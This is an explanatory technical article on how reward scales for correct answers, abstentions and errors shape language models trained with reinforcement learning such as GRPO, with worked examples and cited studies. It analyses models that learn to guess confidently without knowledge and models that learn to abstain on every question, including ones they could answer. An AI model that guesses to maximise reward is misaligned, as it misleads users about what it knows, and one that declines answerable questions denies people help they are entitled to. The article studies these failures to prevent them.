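# Degenerate policies from miscalibrated reward scales in language model training

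## How language models are rewarded for answering or abstaining

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then shape how it responds to requests, often through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response, a grader assigns the response a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Researchers call the model in this role a policy, meaning a rule for choosing responses. For factual questions and mathematics, the grader can compare the final answer with a known one, but the right reward for "I don't know" is less obvious. If that reward is badly chosen, training can produce a model that never answers or one that never declines to answer.

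In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as the true date is in autumn. A model asked such a question can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or abstain, and there are two common ways to reward these outcomes.

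| Response | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|
| The right date | +1 | +1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| A wrong date | 0 | −1 |

The columns differ only in the reward for a wrong answer, which can change whether answering or abstaining has the higher average reward. A model that picks a day at random is right once in 365 tries. Its guesses average about 0.003 under the binary reward, slightly more than the 0 for abstaining, but about −0.995 under the ternary reward. If the model is right nine times in ten, answering is better under both rules, averaging 0.9 and 0.8. With these ternary values, answering and abstaining have the same average reward when the model has a 50% chance of being right.

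Some developers write the binary reward as +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a training method built on the ternary reward, uses this version in its comparison runs. The incentive stays the same because a wrong answer and an abstention still receive the same reward.

A ternary reward also needs a grader that can recognise an abstention. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option to four-option questions from medical entrance exams. They prompted the model to choose it unless it was certain of the answer, and to put the chosen letter between fixed tags where a simple pattern-matching program could find it. For open-ended mathematics, they had the model write either its answer or "I Don't Know" inside a box.

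### Why developers added a third value

The argument for treating abstention separately starts from an analogy with exams. Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech and one of Kalai's co-authors, told IBM Think that a student who guesses might get lucky, whereas "leaving it blank guarantees a zero".

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under binary grading, which gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for everything else, including abstentions. Whatever the test-taker believes about which response is correct, some response must have at least a small chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero, while an abstention scores exactly zero. They illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never states a falsehood. Model B is the same except that it guesses wherever A would abstain, so it scores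 higher under binary grading.

They also examined ten popular benchmarks to see how common such grading is. Nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade each response from 1 to 10, but its rubric suggests that an honest "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

The proof concerns what maximises a score, but whether a real model learns to guess is an empirical question, and most developers do not train directly on benchmark questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, explains that the incentive to guess still reaches the model because developers choose their data, architectures and algorithms by looking at benchmark scores. In reinforcement learning with a binary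 reward, the incentive acts directly because the score is the training signal.

Kalai and colleagues propose an old remedy for evaluations, which is to penalise errors. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a growing number of researchers now apply the same rule in training. Few people dispute that a correct answer should rank above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published guidance uses this ranking, but the guidance attaches no numbers to it. Anyone who trains with a ternary reward has to choose a value for each of the three outcomes.

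*Learning When Not to Answer* (Godin, Kumar and Mittal, 2019) trained a system to answer questions by searching a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between things. When a correct answer and "no answer" earned the same reward, the system learned to say "no answer" every time. The paper settled on a ternary reward of +10 for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −0.1 for a wrong one. On a public dataset, the share of given answers that were correct rose from 24.75% to 40.11%, while the system answered 58% of the questions.

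### One training step

Wei et al. and Jha et al. both trained their models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops this model and instead compares each response with others to the same question.

A step begins with sampling. For one question the model produces a group of G responses: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 8 in the runs of Jha and colleagues. The grader gives each response i a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes the mean m and the standard deviation s of the group's rewards, and from these the group-normalised advantage of each response:

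Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, which is positive if the response's reward is above its group's average and negative if it is below. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain from moving a probability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that practitioners often sample far more responses per question with GRPO than with older methods, because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others in its group.

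Suppose a hard question yields eight responses, of which two are correct, two are abstentions and four are wrong.

| Response | Number in group | Advantage, binary reward | Advantage, ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| Abstention | 2 | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | 4 | −0.58 | −0.90 |

With the binary reward, the update penalizes abstentions as much as wrong answers. With the ternary reward, the group's mean is −0.25, so an abstention's reward of 0 is slightly above the mean and the update makes abstaining a little more likely. If an easier question yields five correct responses, two abstentions and one wrong answer, the mean rises to +0.5 and the advantage of an abstention falls to −0.71, even though its reward is still 0. With these three reward values, an abstention has a positive advantage exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in its group.

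The update can favour abstaining even when a group contains correct responses. Two responses to the hard question above are correct, and the update still favours abstaining. Wei and colleagues therefore simplify slightly too much when they class every group with an abstention and at least one correct response as penalising abstention.

Their smallest example is a group of two responses, one an abstention and the other a wrong answer. Under the binary reward, both earn −1, which equals the group mean, so both advantages are zero. Under the ternary reward, the abstention earns 0 and the wrong answer earns −1, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. The binary reward makes this group uniform, meaning that every response earns the same reward. A uniform group provides no learning signal, whether its responses are all excellent or all terrible.

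Uniform groups become more common as a model improves, because it answers more questions correctly on every attempt. *DAPO* (2025), a modified form of GRPO, draws extra questions and discards those where the responses are all correct or all incorrect. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives the condition for keeping a question as a share of correct responses strictly between 0 and 1. That condition works for a binary reward but would have to change for a ternary one, because a group of wrong answers and abstentions contains no correct response but still gives a clear signal in favour of abstaining. A group made up only of abstentions is uniform under either reward.

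The last part of the step is the KL anchor, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute the divergence, one samples responses from the current model, divides each response's probability under that model by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two models agree. If a model began by abstaining on 5% of questions and now abstains on half of them, the divergence for the choice between answering and abstaining is about 0.83. *DeepSeekMath* multiplies the divergence by a coefficient, 0.04 in its experiments, and subtracts it from the quantity that training maximises, so a change in behaviour helps only if it adds more reward than penalty.

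Without such a penalty, the model may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) raises this risk about DAPO, which omits the penalty to encourage exploration. The penalty depends only on distance from the starting model, not on whether the model could have answered the questions on which it has started to abstain.

### Coverage, risk and the two degenerate policies

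To judge the trained model, we need to know how often it answers and how often those answers are wrong. Both measures come from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to classify. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let an image classifier reject the pictures it was least confident about. They could then guarantee, with 99.9% probability, that the right label would be missing from its top five guesses at most 2% of the time, while the classifier still handled almost 60% of the test pictures.

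Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the Kalai paper, gives figures for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52, got 22 right and got 26 wrong, so its coverage is 48% and its risk is 26/48, or about 54%. The older o4-mini abstained on 1, got 24 right and got 75 wrong, for a coverage of 99% and a risk of about 76%. OpenAI's own "error rate" divides the wrong answers by all the questions, including those the model abstained on, so gpt-5-thinking-mini has an error rate of only 26%.

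On these results, o4-mini would score higher under the binary reward, averaging 0.24 against 0.22 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The ternary reward would reverse the order, giving o4-mini an average of −0.51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.04. The average ternary reward is the share of correct responses minus the share of wrong ones. Wei and colleagues call this difference truthfulness and use it as their main measure of success.

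A model that declines to give its least certain answers makes fewer mistakes but also helps less often, so lowering risk usually lowers coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two standard ways to handle this trade-off. A developer can set a maximum risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize risk. With a ternary reward, the developer sets scores for errors and abstentions instead of a limit on risk or coverage, and finds out the resulting risk and coverage after training.

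Coverage is sometimes 0% or 100%. Jha and colleagues got both results from the same small model, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, on the medical exam questions by changing only the reward for abstaining. The trained model said "I don't know" to every test question in one run, while in another it never abstained and got about half of the questions wrong.

The two degenerate policies are blanket abstention and always guessing. In both, the model makes the same choice whatever the question. A model that always abstains makes no errors, but it is useless because it declines even the questions it could answer correctly. A model that always guesses answers even when it has no basis for an answer, so users cannot tell from its willingness to answer which answers to trust.

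## What a reward scale asks the model to do

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly. Call the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer C, A and W. An answer earns C with probability p and W with probability 1 − p, so its expected reward is pC + (1 − p)W. An abstention earns A whatever the model knows. The two are equal when p is

t* = (A − W) / (C − W)

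This value is the break-even confidence. Answering has the higher expected reward when p is above t*, and abstaining does when p is below it. t* is also A's position between W and C, as a fraction of the distance from W to C. If the reward for abstaining is a quarter of the way from the reward for a wrong answer to the reward for a correct one, abstaining has the higher expected reward whenever the model has less than a 25% chance of being right.

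Developers usually write the reward scale's three values in one of two ways. The first gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a reward a, chosen by the developer, for abstaining, so the break-even confidence is (1 + a)/2. The second gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and −λ for a wrong answer, where the developer chooses the error penalty λ, so the break-even confidence is λ/(1 + λ). The two are equal when λ = (1 + a)/(1 − a), so every a between −1 and 1 has a matching λ.

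| Abstention reward a | Error penalty λ | Break-even confidence t* |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.98 | 99 | 99% |

The penalty is easy to misjudge because it grows much faster than the threshold. Kalai and colleagues suggest three confidence targets for evaluations: 0.5 with a penalty of 1, 0.75 with a penalty of 2, and 0.9 with a penalty of 9. The middle pair does not fit the formula, which gives a penalty of 3 for a target of 0.75. A penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile from about 67% confidence.

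A developer can also pick the threshold first and work backwards to the abstention reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a risk threshold t and the rule that a model should abstain exactly when its confidence is below t. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the matching abstention reward as 2t − 1, which comes from setting (1 + a)/2 equal to t and solving for a. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the break-even confidence equals the abstention reward.

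Godin and colleagues settled on a scale of +10 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −0.1 for an error. By the formula, its break-even confidence is only about 1%, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining unless the model is almost certain to be wrong. Their system still declined 42% of the questions. Either it had almost no chance of answering those correctly, or training had not reached the best policy.

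### Chow's reject rule

This threshold is much older than language models. Chow (1957) treated machine character recognition as a statistical inference problem and assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. Researchers usually credit the threshold rule to his 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, and call it Chow's rule.

Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule using a cost of 0 for a correct label, 1 for a wrong label and c for a rejection. The best classifier rejects an input when its most probable label has a probability of 1 − c or less, and otherwise outputs that label, so 1 − c is the break-even confidence. For arbitrary costs, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates the threshold to the extra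 cost of rejecting rather than being right, divided by the extra cost of being wrong rather than right. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives t*.

Most of this literature assumes that c is below 0.5, which corresponds to a positive a. A classifier should then reject whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. Charoenphakdee and colleagues consider this suitable when the aim is to avoid harmful mistakes. Language model developers have no such convention. The common choice of a = 0 is on the boundary, and when a is negative, the best policy gives some answers that are probably wrong.

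Chow's rule depends only on whether the most likely label's probability exceeds the threshold 1 − c. If c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, because both are above 0.8. Charoenphakdee and colleagues use this to train classifiers that estimate whether the probability exceeds the threshold without estimating the probability itself.

### Moving all three values together

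Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows that adding a constant to every cost, or multiplying every cost by a positive number, does not change the best decisions. The same holds for rewards. Adding a constant leaves A − W and C − W unchanged, and multiplying by a positive number leaves their ratio unchanged. So although a developer chooses three numbers, only the ratio of A − W to C − W affects which questions are worth answering.

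Elkan also explains that an option is never worth choosing if another dominates it, meaning the other is at least as good in every possible situation. Under the binary reward, answering dominates abstaining, so t* is 0. If a correct answer and an abstention receive the same reward, abstaining dominates and t* is 1. The system of Godin and colleagues declined every question under such rewards because even a correct answer earned no more than abstaining.

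Two scales with the same t* can train a model differently. The scales (+1, 0.8, −1) and (+1, 0, −9) both have a break-even confidence of 90%. If the model is 95% likely to be right, answering beats abstaining by 0.1 on average under the first and by 0.5 under the second. If the training algorithm uses these differences directly, the incentive to answer is five times as strong under the second scale.

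The KL anchor makes the difference matter even after long training. Che and colleagues analyse a simple case in which training adjusts a separate number for each question, the log-odds of answering it. They show that this number settles at

v₀ + m/β

where v₀ is its starting value, m is the expected gain from answering rather than abstaining, and β is the anchor's coefficient. Take a question that the model gets right 45% of the time, with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, so that m is −0.1. If the model starts by answering it 88% of the time (v₀ = 2) and β is 0.04, it ends up answering 38% of the time. Dividing all three rewards by ten leaves t* at 50%, but the model now answers 85% of the time, because the anchor outweighs the smaller rewards. Multiplying them by ten instead makes it abstain almost always, as Chow's rule requires. Rescaling the rewards by some factor has the same effect as dividing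 β by that factor.

Adding a constant to all three rewards does not change m, but it can make individual updates noisier if the algorithm does not subtract an average. In GRPO, group normalisation cancels the effects of shifting and rescaling the rewards, but it distorts the chosen values in other ways.

Elkan warns that it is easy to measure the values from different baselines by mistake. A well-known set of German credit data comes with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the other two outcomes. But refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the applicant is, so both refusals should have the same cost. The 1 is a profit the bank missed, while the 5 is money it lost.

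Pan and colleagues run into a similar problem. They set the ideal reward for abstaining at 1 − 2p, the expected loss it avoids minus the expected gain it gives up. But the expected reward for answering, 2p − 1, already includes both. Counting them again leaves the break-even confidence at 50% and doubles the gap in expected reward between answering and abstaining.

### A worked example with 100 questions

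Suppose a model faces 100 questions in three groups and can tell which group each question belongs to. Its chance p of being right is 0.9 on 30 of the questions, 0.45 on 40 and 0.1 on 30. A group is worth answering when a is below 2p − 1, which is 0.8, −0.1 and −0.8 for the three groups. The table gives the best policy for each range of a, with the expected numbers of correct and wrong answers.

| Abstention reward a | Error penalty λ | Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Risk |
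|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.8 | Below 0.11 | 100% | 48 | 52 | 52% |
| −0.8 to −0.1 | 0.11 to 0.82 | 70% | 45 | 25 | 36% |
| −0.1 to 0.8 | 0.82 to 9 | 30% | 27 | 3 | 10% |
| Above 0.8 | Above 9 | 0% | 0 | 0 | None given |

Most changes to a don't affect the best policy here. For example, raising it from 0 to 0.7 has no effect. But raising it from −0.12 to −0.08 cuts the best policy's coverage from 70% to 30%, because a passes the value at which the 40 middle questions break even. The model then gives 18 fewer correct answers and 22 fewer wrong ones.

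The two policies' rewards barely differ at that point. With a = −0.12, answering 70 questions earns a total of 16.4 and answering 30 earns 15.6. With a = −0.08, the totals are 17.6 and 18.4. The difference is 0.8 in each case, or 0.008 per question, so a developer watching only the average reward could easily miss a change that more than halves coverage.

Real models do not have just three levels of confidence. If their chances of success are spread out, the best coverage changes gradually with a, and it changes fastest where many questions have a chance of success close to t*. The effect of a small change in a therefore depends on the questions as well as on the scale.

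As the example shows, one value of a can lead the model to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones. So Pan and colleagues are not quite right to object that a fixed abstention reward treats all questions as equally difficult. A fixed scale does, however, assume that a mistake is equally bad on every question.

### If the model cannot tell the questions apart

Now suppose that the questions and their chances of success are the same, but the model cannot distinguish the groups. Its average accuracy is 48%, so answering any question has an expected reward of 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04. If a is below −0.04, the best policy is to answer everything, and if a is above −0.04, it is to answer nothing. A coverage of 70% or 30% is no longer the single best choice for any value of a.

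With a = 0, the model in the original example could earn 24 by answering its 30 best questions. A model with the same knowledge that cannot identify those questions does best by abstaining on all 100 and earning nothing.

Most models fall between these extremes. Che and colleagues simulated a model with a 0.9 chance of success on some questions and a 0.2 chance on others, averaging 0.55. They set the penalty λ to 4.5, which puts the break-even confidence at about 82%, and varied how well an internal signal separated the two kinds of question. The best possible coverage was 46.9% with a strong signal, 25.9% with a medium one and 3.5% with a weak one. The penalty was the same in all three cases, so a developer who blamed it for the 3.5% coverage would miss that a better signal could raise coverage more than tenfold.

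### Three reasons for a degenerate policy

When a trained model answers everything or nothing, there are three possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

The scale may be wrong. If a is 0.85 in the 100-question example, t* is 92.5%, and the model's chance of being right is lower than that even on its best questions. The best policy is then to abstain on every question, although the model can identify exactly which ones it is likely to get right. Lowering a to 0.7 would make 30 of the questions worth answering. An error in the other direction, such as a = −0.9, makes always guessing the best policy, even on questions the model gets wrong nine times in ten.

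Alternatively, the model may be unable to rank its own answers. The degenerate policy is still the best one it can carry out, but changing *a* only replaces one degenerate policy with the other. The model needs a better way to tell which of its answers are likely to be right.

The last possibility is that learning failed. The model already has the information it needs to follow a better policy under the scale, but training did not find that policy or moved away from it. Che and colleagues saw this happen in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. Answering those questions would have earned more reward than declining them, so declining was not the best policy under the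 scale.

A useful first test of a model that always abstains is to force it to answer and measure its accuracy. If its accuracy is below t* on every kind of question it can distinguish, blanket abstention is the best policy under the scale. If its accuracy is above t* on some group of questions it can distinguish, blanket abstention is a failure of learning. High accuracy on a group picked out by the researcher does not establish such a failure, because the model may be unable to distinguish those questions from the rest.

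### Three harder cases

A very difficult set of questions can make blanket abstention look like a good policy. Che and colleagues cite results from AA-Omniscience, a 2025 knowledge test on which at least 33 of more than 36 frontier models scored below zero with λ = 1. Each of those models would have scored higher by never answering, but this doesn't show that never answering was the best they could have done.

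Experiments by Davidov and colleagues illustrate the gap. They trained a small network to estimate a language model's chance of solving a problem from its internal activations as it worked, and to stop the model when that chance was too low. Phi-3 solved 16% of OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems. When the network stopped it on 90% of the problems, it solved 64% of the rest. With simpler methods that stopped it equally often, it solved 34% of the rest.

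With a = 0, answering 100 such problems would earn −68. Answering ten with 64% accuracy would earn 2.8, so blanket abstention, which earns 0, would not be the best available policy. Answering ten with 34% accuracy would earn −3.2, which is worse than abstaining. The model and the problems are the same in both cases, so which policies are available depends on how well the model predicts its chances of success, and on whether it decides before starting a problem or partway through. If no signal could pick out problems with a better than even chance of success, abstaining on the whole set would be right, and it would not be a degenerate policy if the same model still answered easier questions.

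Multiple-choice tests raise the opposite problem. Blind guessing on a question with four options is right 25% of the time, so always guessing is the best policy whenever a is below −0.5, even for a model that knows nothing. On a true-or-false test, the same happens whenever a is below 0. With a = −0.25, a model with no knowledge should guess on true-or-false questions and abstain on four-option ones. In general, with k equally likely options, abstaining beats a blind guess only if λ is above 1/(k − 1). A scale with a lower λ is wrong if the developer wants "I don't know" to reveal ignorance, but it may be reasonable for a quiz where wrong guesses do no harm.

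Very low coverage can also be correct. Suppose a wrong answer is 99 times as bad as a correct one is good, which puts t* at 99%. If a model has a 99.5% chance of being right on 5 questions and a 90% chance on the other 95, it should answer only the 5. The expected reward for answering is 0.5 on each of those 5 and about −9 on each of the others. Abstaining on 95% of questions is the best policy here, and it is not degenerate, because the model still treats the two groups differently.

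Elkan gives an example in which the stakes vary from case to case. A bank that approves a card payment earns 2% of the amount if the payment is legitimate and loses all of it if it is fraudulent. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20. On these figures, how sure the bank should be before approving a payment depends on the amount. It should approve a $100 payment if it is at least 85% sure it is legitimate, but a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96% sure.

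### What makes a scale miscalibrated

A reward scale is miscalibrated when its break-even confidence differs from the confidence at which an answer is worth giving in practice. If a medical service wants answers only when they are at least 95% likely to be right, a scale with a = 0 is badly miscalibrated, because the best policy under it also gives answers that are 51% likely to be right. The resulting model may well answer some questions and decline others, so it need not be degenerate. A degenerate policy also does not prove that the scale is miscalibrated, since the model may be unable to rank its answers or training may have failed.

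Finding the right threshold is difficult. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect the harm that errors cause, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) similarly criticizes training with fixed rewards for building in one attitude to risk, which the model cannot later adapt to different users. A scale that is well calibrated for someone collecting ideas can be miscalibrated for someone checking a drug dose.

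Miscalibrated confidence is a different problem from a miscalibrated reward scale. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual definition of good calibration, which is that a fraction p of the answers a model presents with confidence p are correct. A model that presents answers with 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time is overconfident, whatever rewards its developers chose.

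Wrong confidence estimates can lead to bad decisions even if the reward scale is right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities contain large errors. The harm depends on the kind of error. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers tend to give probabilities that are too extreme but still rank examples correctly. He recommends finding a new threshold by experiment, which can work because the ranking is correct but would not fix a wrong ranking.

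In training with a ternary reward, the model's stated confidence does not affect the reward. If an internal signal identifies a group of questions that the model gets right 60% of the time, answering them earns an average of 0.2 on the (+1, a, −1) scale, even if the model would state 90% confidence. With a = 0.5, abstaining earns more, so the best policy is to abstain on that group. Overconfidence causes harm if the developer instead compares the stated 90% with the 75% threshold after training, because the system would then answer all of those questions.

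## Always guessing when abstention pays too little

A model may answer every question because guessing earns the most reward. It may also do so when abstaining would earn more on some questions, if it abstains too rarely during training for the algorithm to reinforce abstention. Raising the reward for abstaining corrects the first problem but may not affect the second.

### When guessing earns the most

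Guessing is always worthwhile if abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, as under the binary reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which trains models with an error penalty λ, treats λ = 0 as the ordinary case of a model that always answers. Setting a = −1 has the same effect, and models trained with that value in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) answered nearly every question.

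The reward for abstaining can also be higher than the reward for an error and still be too low. In the medical exam run where Granite never abstained, Jha and colleagues set the abstention reward a to −0.5, the break-even point for a blind guess among four options, so even slight knowledge made guessing the better choice. Lucky guesses are much rarer on open-ended questions. When the question asks for a birthday, abstaining is better than a blind guess once a is above about −0.995.

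With the binary reward, GRPO also never reinforces an abstention, because an abstention's advantage is never positive. Wrong answers receive the same advantages as abstentions, but reinforcing correct answers makes the model more likely to answer at all, which indirectly raises the probability of wrong answers.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way on 19,200 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, although the prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. On held-out questions, abstention fell from 6.0% to 0.0%. Correct answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, and wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7%.

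This model improved by most measures. Even its average ternary reward with a = 0 rose from −0.17 to 0.13, so a developer watching accuracy, errors or that average could easily miss that the model had stopped abstaining. It still answered 43.7% of the questions wrongly, while the same model trained with a ternary reward answered only 11.5% wrongly but also gave fewer correct answers.

Every lost abstention becomes a correct or a wrong answer, so the change in wrong answers equals the abstentions lost minus the correct answers gained. The table compares models before and after training with a binary reward. The first two rows come from Gao and colleagues, and the last two from Wei and colleagues. The Wei results are averages over four tests of factual knowledge, with and without retrieved documents.

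| Model and test | Abstained (%) | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 6.0 → 0.0 | 38.7 → 56.3 | 55.3 → 43.7 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 32.5 → 0.0 | 23.0 → 37.0 | 44.5 → 63.0 |
| Llama, four tests with documents | 8.2 → 0.1 | 37.7 → 52.2 | 54.1 → 47.7 |
| Llama, four tests without documents | 14.8 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 36.7 | 53.1 → 63.3 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but wrong answers also rose in two of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct originally abstained on about a third of the questions. Its abstention rate fell by 32.5 points while its accuracy rose by only 14, so it gave more wrong answers. Its risk still fell slightly, from 66% to 63%, because it answered many more questions. Neither accuracy nor risk alone would therefore have revealed the problem.

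The damage is greatest on hard questions. Wei and colleagues selected questions that almost none of their methods could answer, and the model trained with a binary reward answered nearly all of them incorrectly. Taking a majority vote over many responses did not restore abstention, although majority voting had increased both abstention and accuracy before training.

A very easy training set can produce a similar result under a more generous reward. Gao and colleagues trained Llama on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, with a reward that favours abstaining only when none of the eight sampled responses is correct, which rarely happened. On the ordinary test questions, the trained model abstained on 0.5% and got 51.0% wrong.

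### Lost abstentions on unanswerable questions

Some questions have no right answer, so abstaining on them is correct however much the model knows. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) used such questions to measure how ordinary reinforcement learning affects abstention. The researchers trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems using proximal policy optimisation. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but only correct answers earned a reward.

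They then tested the models on 600 unanswerable word problems, 1,032 factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?", and 246 competition problems altered, for example, by removing a necessary quantity. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, the four models' abstention rates on the three tests were all 16% or lower, and nine of the twelve were 2% or lower. The models had not abstained much before training, so training only partly explains these low rates.

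The training data for these runs contained no unanswerable problems, so the loss must have spread from ordinary ones. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer a possible explanation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to say whether a statement could be derived from given facts and rules. By comparing gradients, they found that an update on a derivable statement initially moved the model's verdict on an underivable one about as much as an update on another underivable statement did. In effect, the update shifted a single bias shared by all questions. If the choice between answering and abstaining works similarly, rewarding answers to solvable problems also makes the model more likely to answer unsolvable ones. Nobody has measured this in the models that Shi and colleagues trained.

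Shi and colleagues restored much of the abstention by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarding only "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of the factual questions. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, abstained on only 4% of the word problems, and did not learn to abstain reliably until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

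This remedy can make abstaining the better choice, but only on problems that might be unanswerable. Let q be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, and p the chance of solving it if it is answerable. The expected reward is q for abstaining and (1 − q)p for answering. With p = 0.5, abstaining is better once q is above one third. If a problem is clearly answerable, q is 0 and guessing is still the best policy, even when the model will almost certainly get it wrong.

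The labels were also imperfect. The unanswerable versions came from OpenAI's o3-mini, and two authors checked a sample by hand and judged about 87% of it valid. Invalid ones could reward the model for abstaining on a problem it could have solved.

### When abstentions are never sampled

Suppose the developer now changes the reward scale so that abstaining has a higher expected reward than guessing on hard questions. The new abstention reward, *a*, affects training only when the model samples an abstention. If a group contains eight answers and no abstentions, the update is the same whether *a* is −0.9 or 0.9.

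Bottman and Oblomkov work out how quickly the signal fades, using a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. If the model answers a question with probability h, the expected push towards answering from a group of G responses is

(G − 1) × h(1 − h) × Δ

where Δ is the expected reward for answering minus the reward for abstaining. When Δ is negative, the push is towards abstaining. The factor h(1 − h) is largest, at 0.25, when the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. If it abstains with probability 0.03%, the factor is about 0.0003, and the push is more than 800 times weaker for the same Δ.

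That 0.03% is the abstention rate Jha and colleagues report for Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct on Hendrycks MATH, a set of hard maths problems with open-ended answers. If every problem has the same abstention rate, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one abstention is

1 − 0.9997⁸ ≈ 0.24%

or about one group in 400. They trained on roughly 8,000 samples, so a single pass would produce about 19 groups with an abstention. Not all of those would encourage abstaining. With a = −0.25, the value they used, an abstention has a positive advantage only if at most two of the other seven responses are correct.

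After training, Granite abstained on none of the test problems and got 66% of them right, up from 46%. Jha and colleagues blame insufficient exploration, a failure to try actions that might turn out to be better.

Their explanation is plausible, but this run alone does not prove it. The break-even confidence at a = −0.25 is 37.5%, well below the trained model's accuracy of 66%. Unless the model could recognise problems it had less than a 37.5% chance of getting right, answering everything was its best policy. The test set also had only around 100 problems, so a model with a true abstention rate of 3% would show no abstentions in about one test out of 20. The base model's 0.03% must come from a larger set, because a single abstention in 100 problems would be 1%.

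Gao and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained Llama in two stages, first with a purely binary reward and then with a reward designed to teach abstention. In the second stage, whenever none of the eight responses to a question was correct, an abstention would have earned +1 and a wrong answer earned −1. Yet the final model abstained on 0.0% of Natural Questions, with 55.5% correct and 44.5% wrong. Training with the binary reward alone gave almost the same result. The final model's abstention rate was also zero on their three other tests.

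They explain that the model no longer abstained in the second stage, so the new reward had no abstentions to reinforce. The original Llama model abstained on 6.0% of the questions. At that rate, about 39% of groups would contain an abstention if abstentions were spread evenly across questions. That would be enough for a new reward to reinforce, but the binary stage eliminated them. When they used the binary reward on only 75% of the first-stage questions and the second-stage reward on the rest, the final model abstained on 47.0%.

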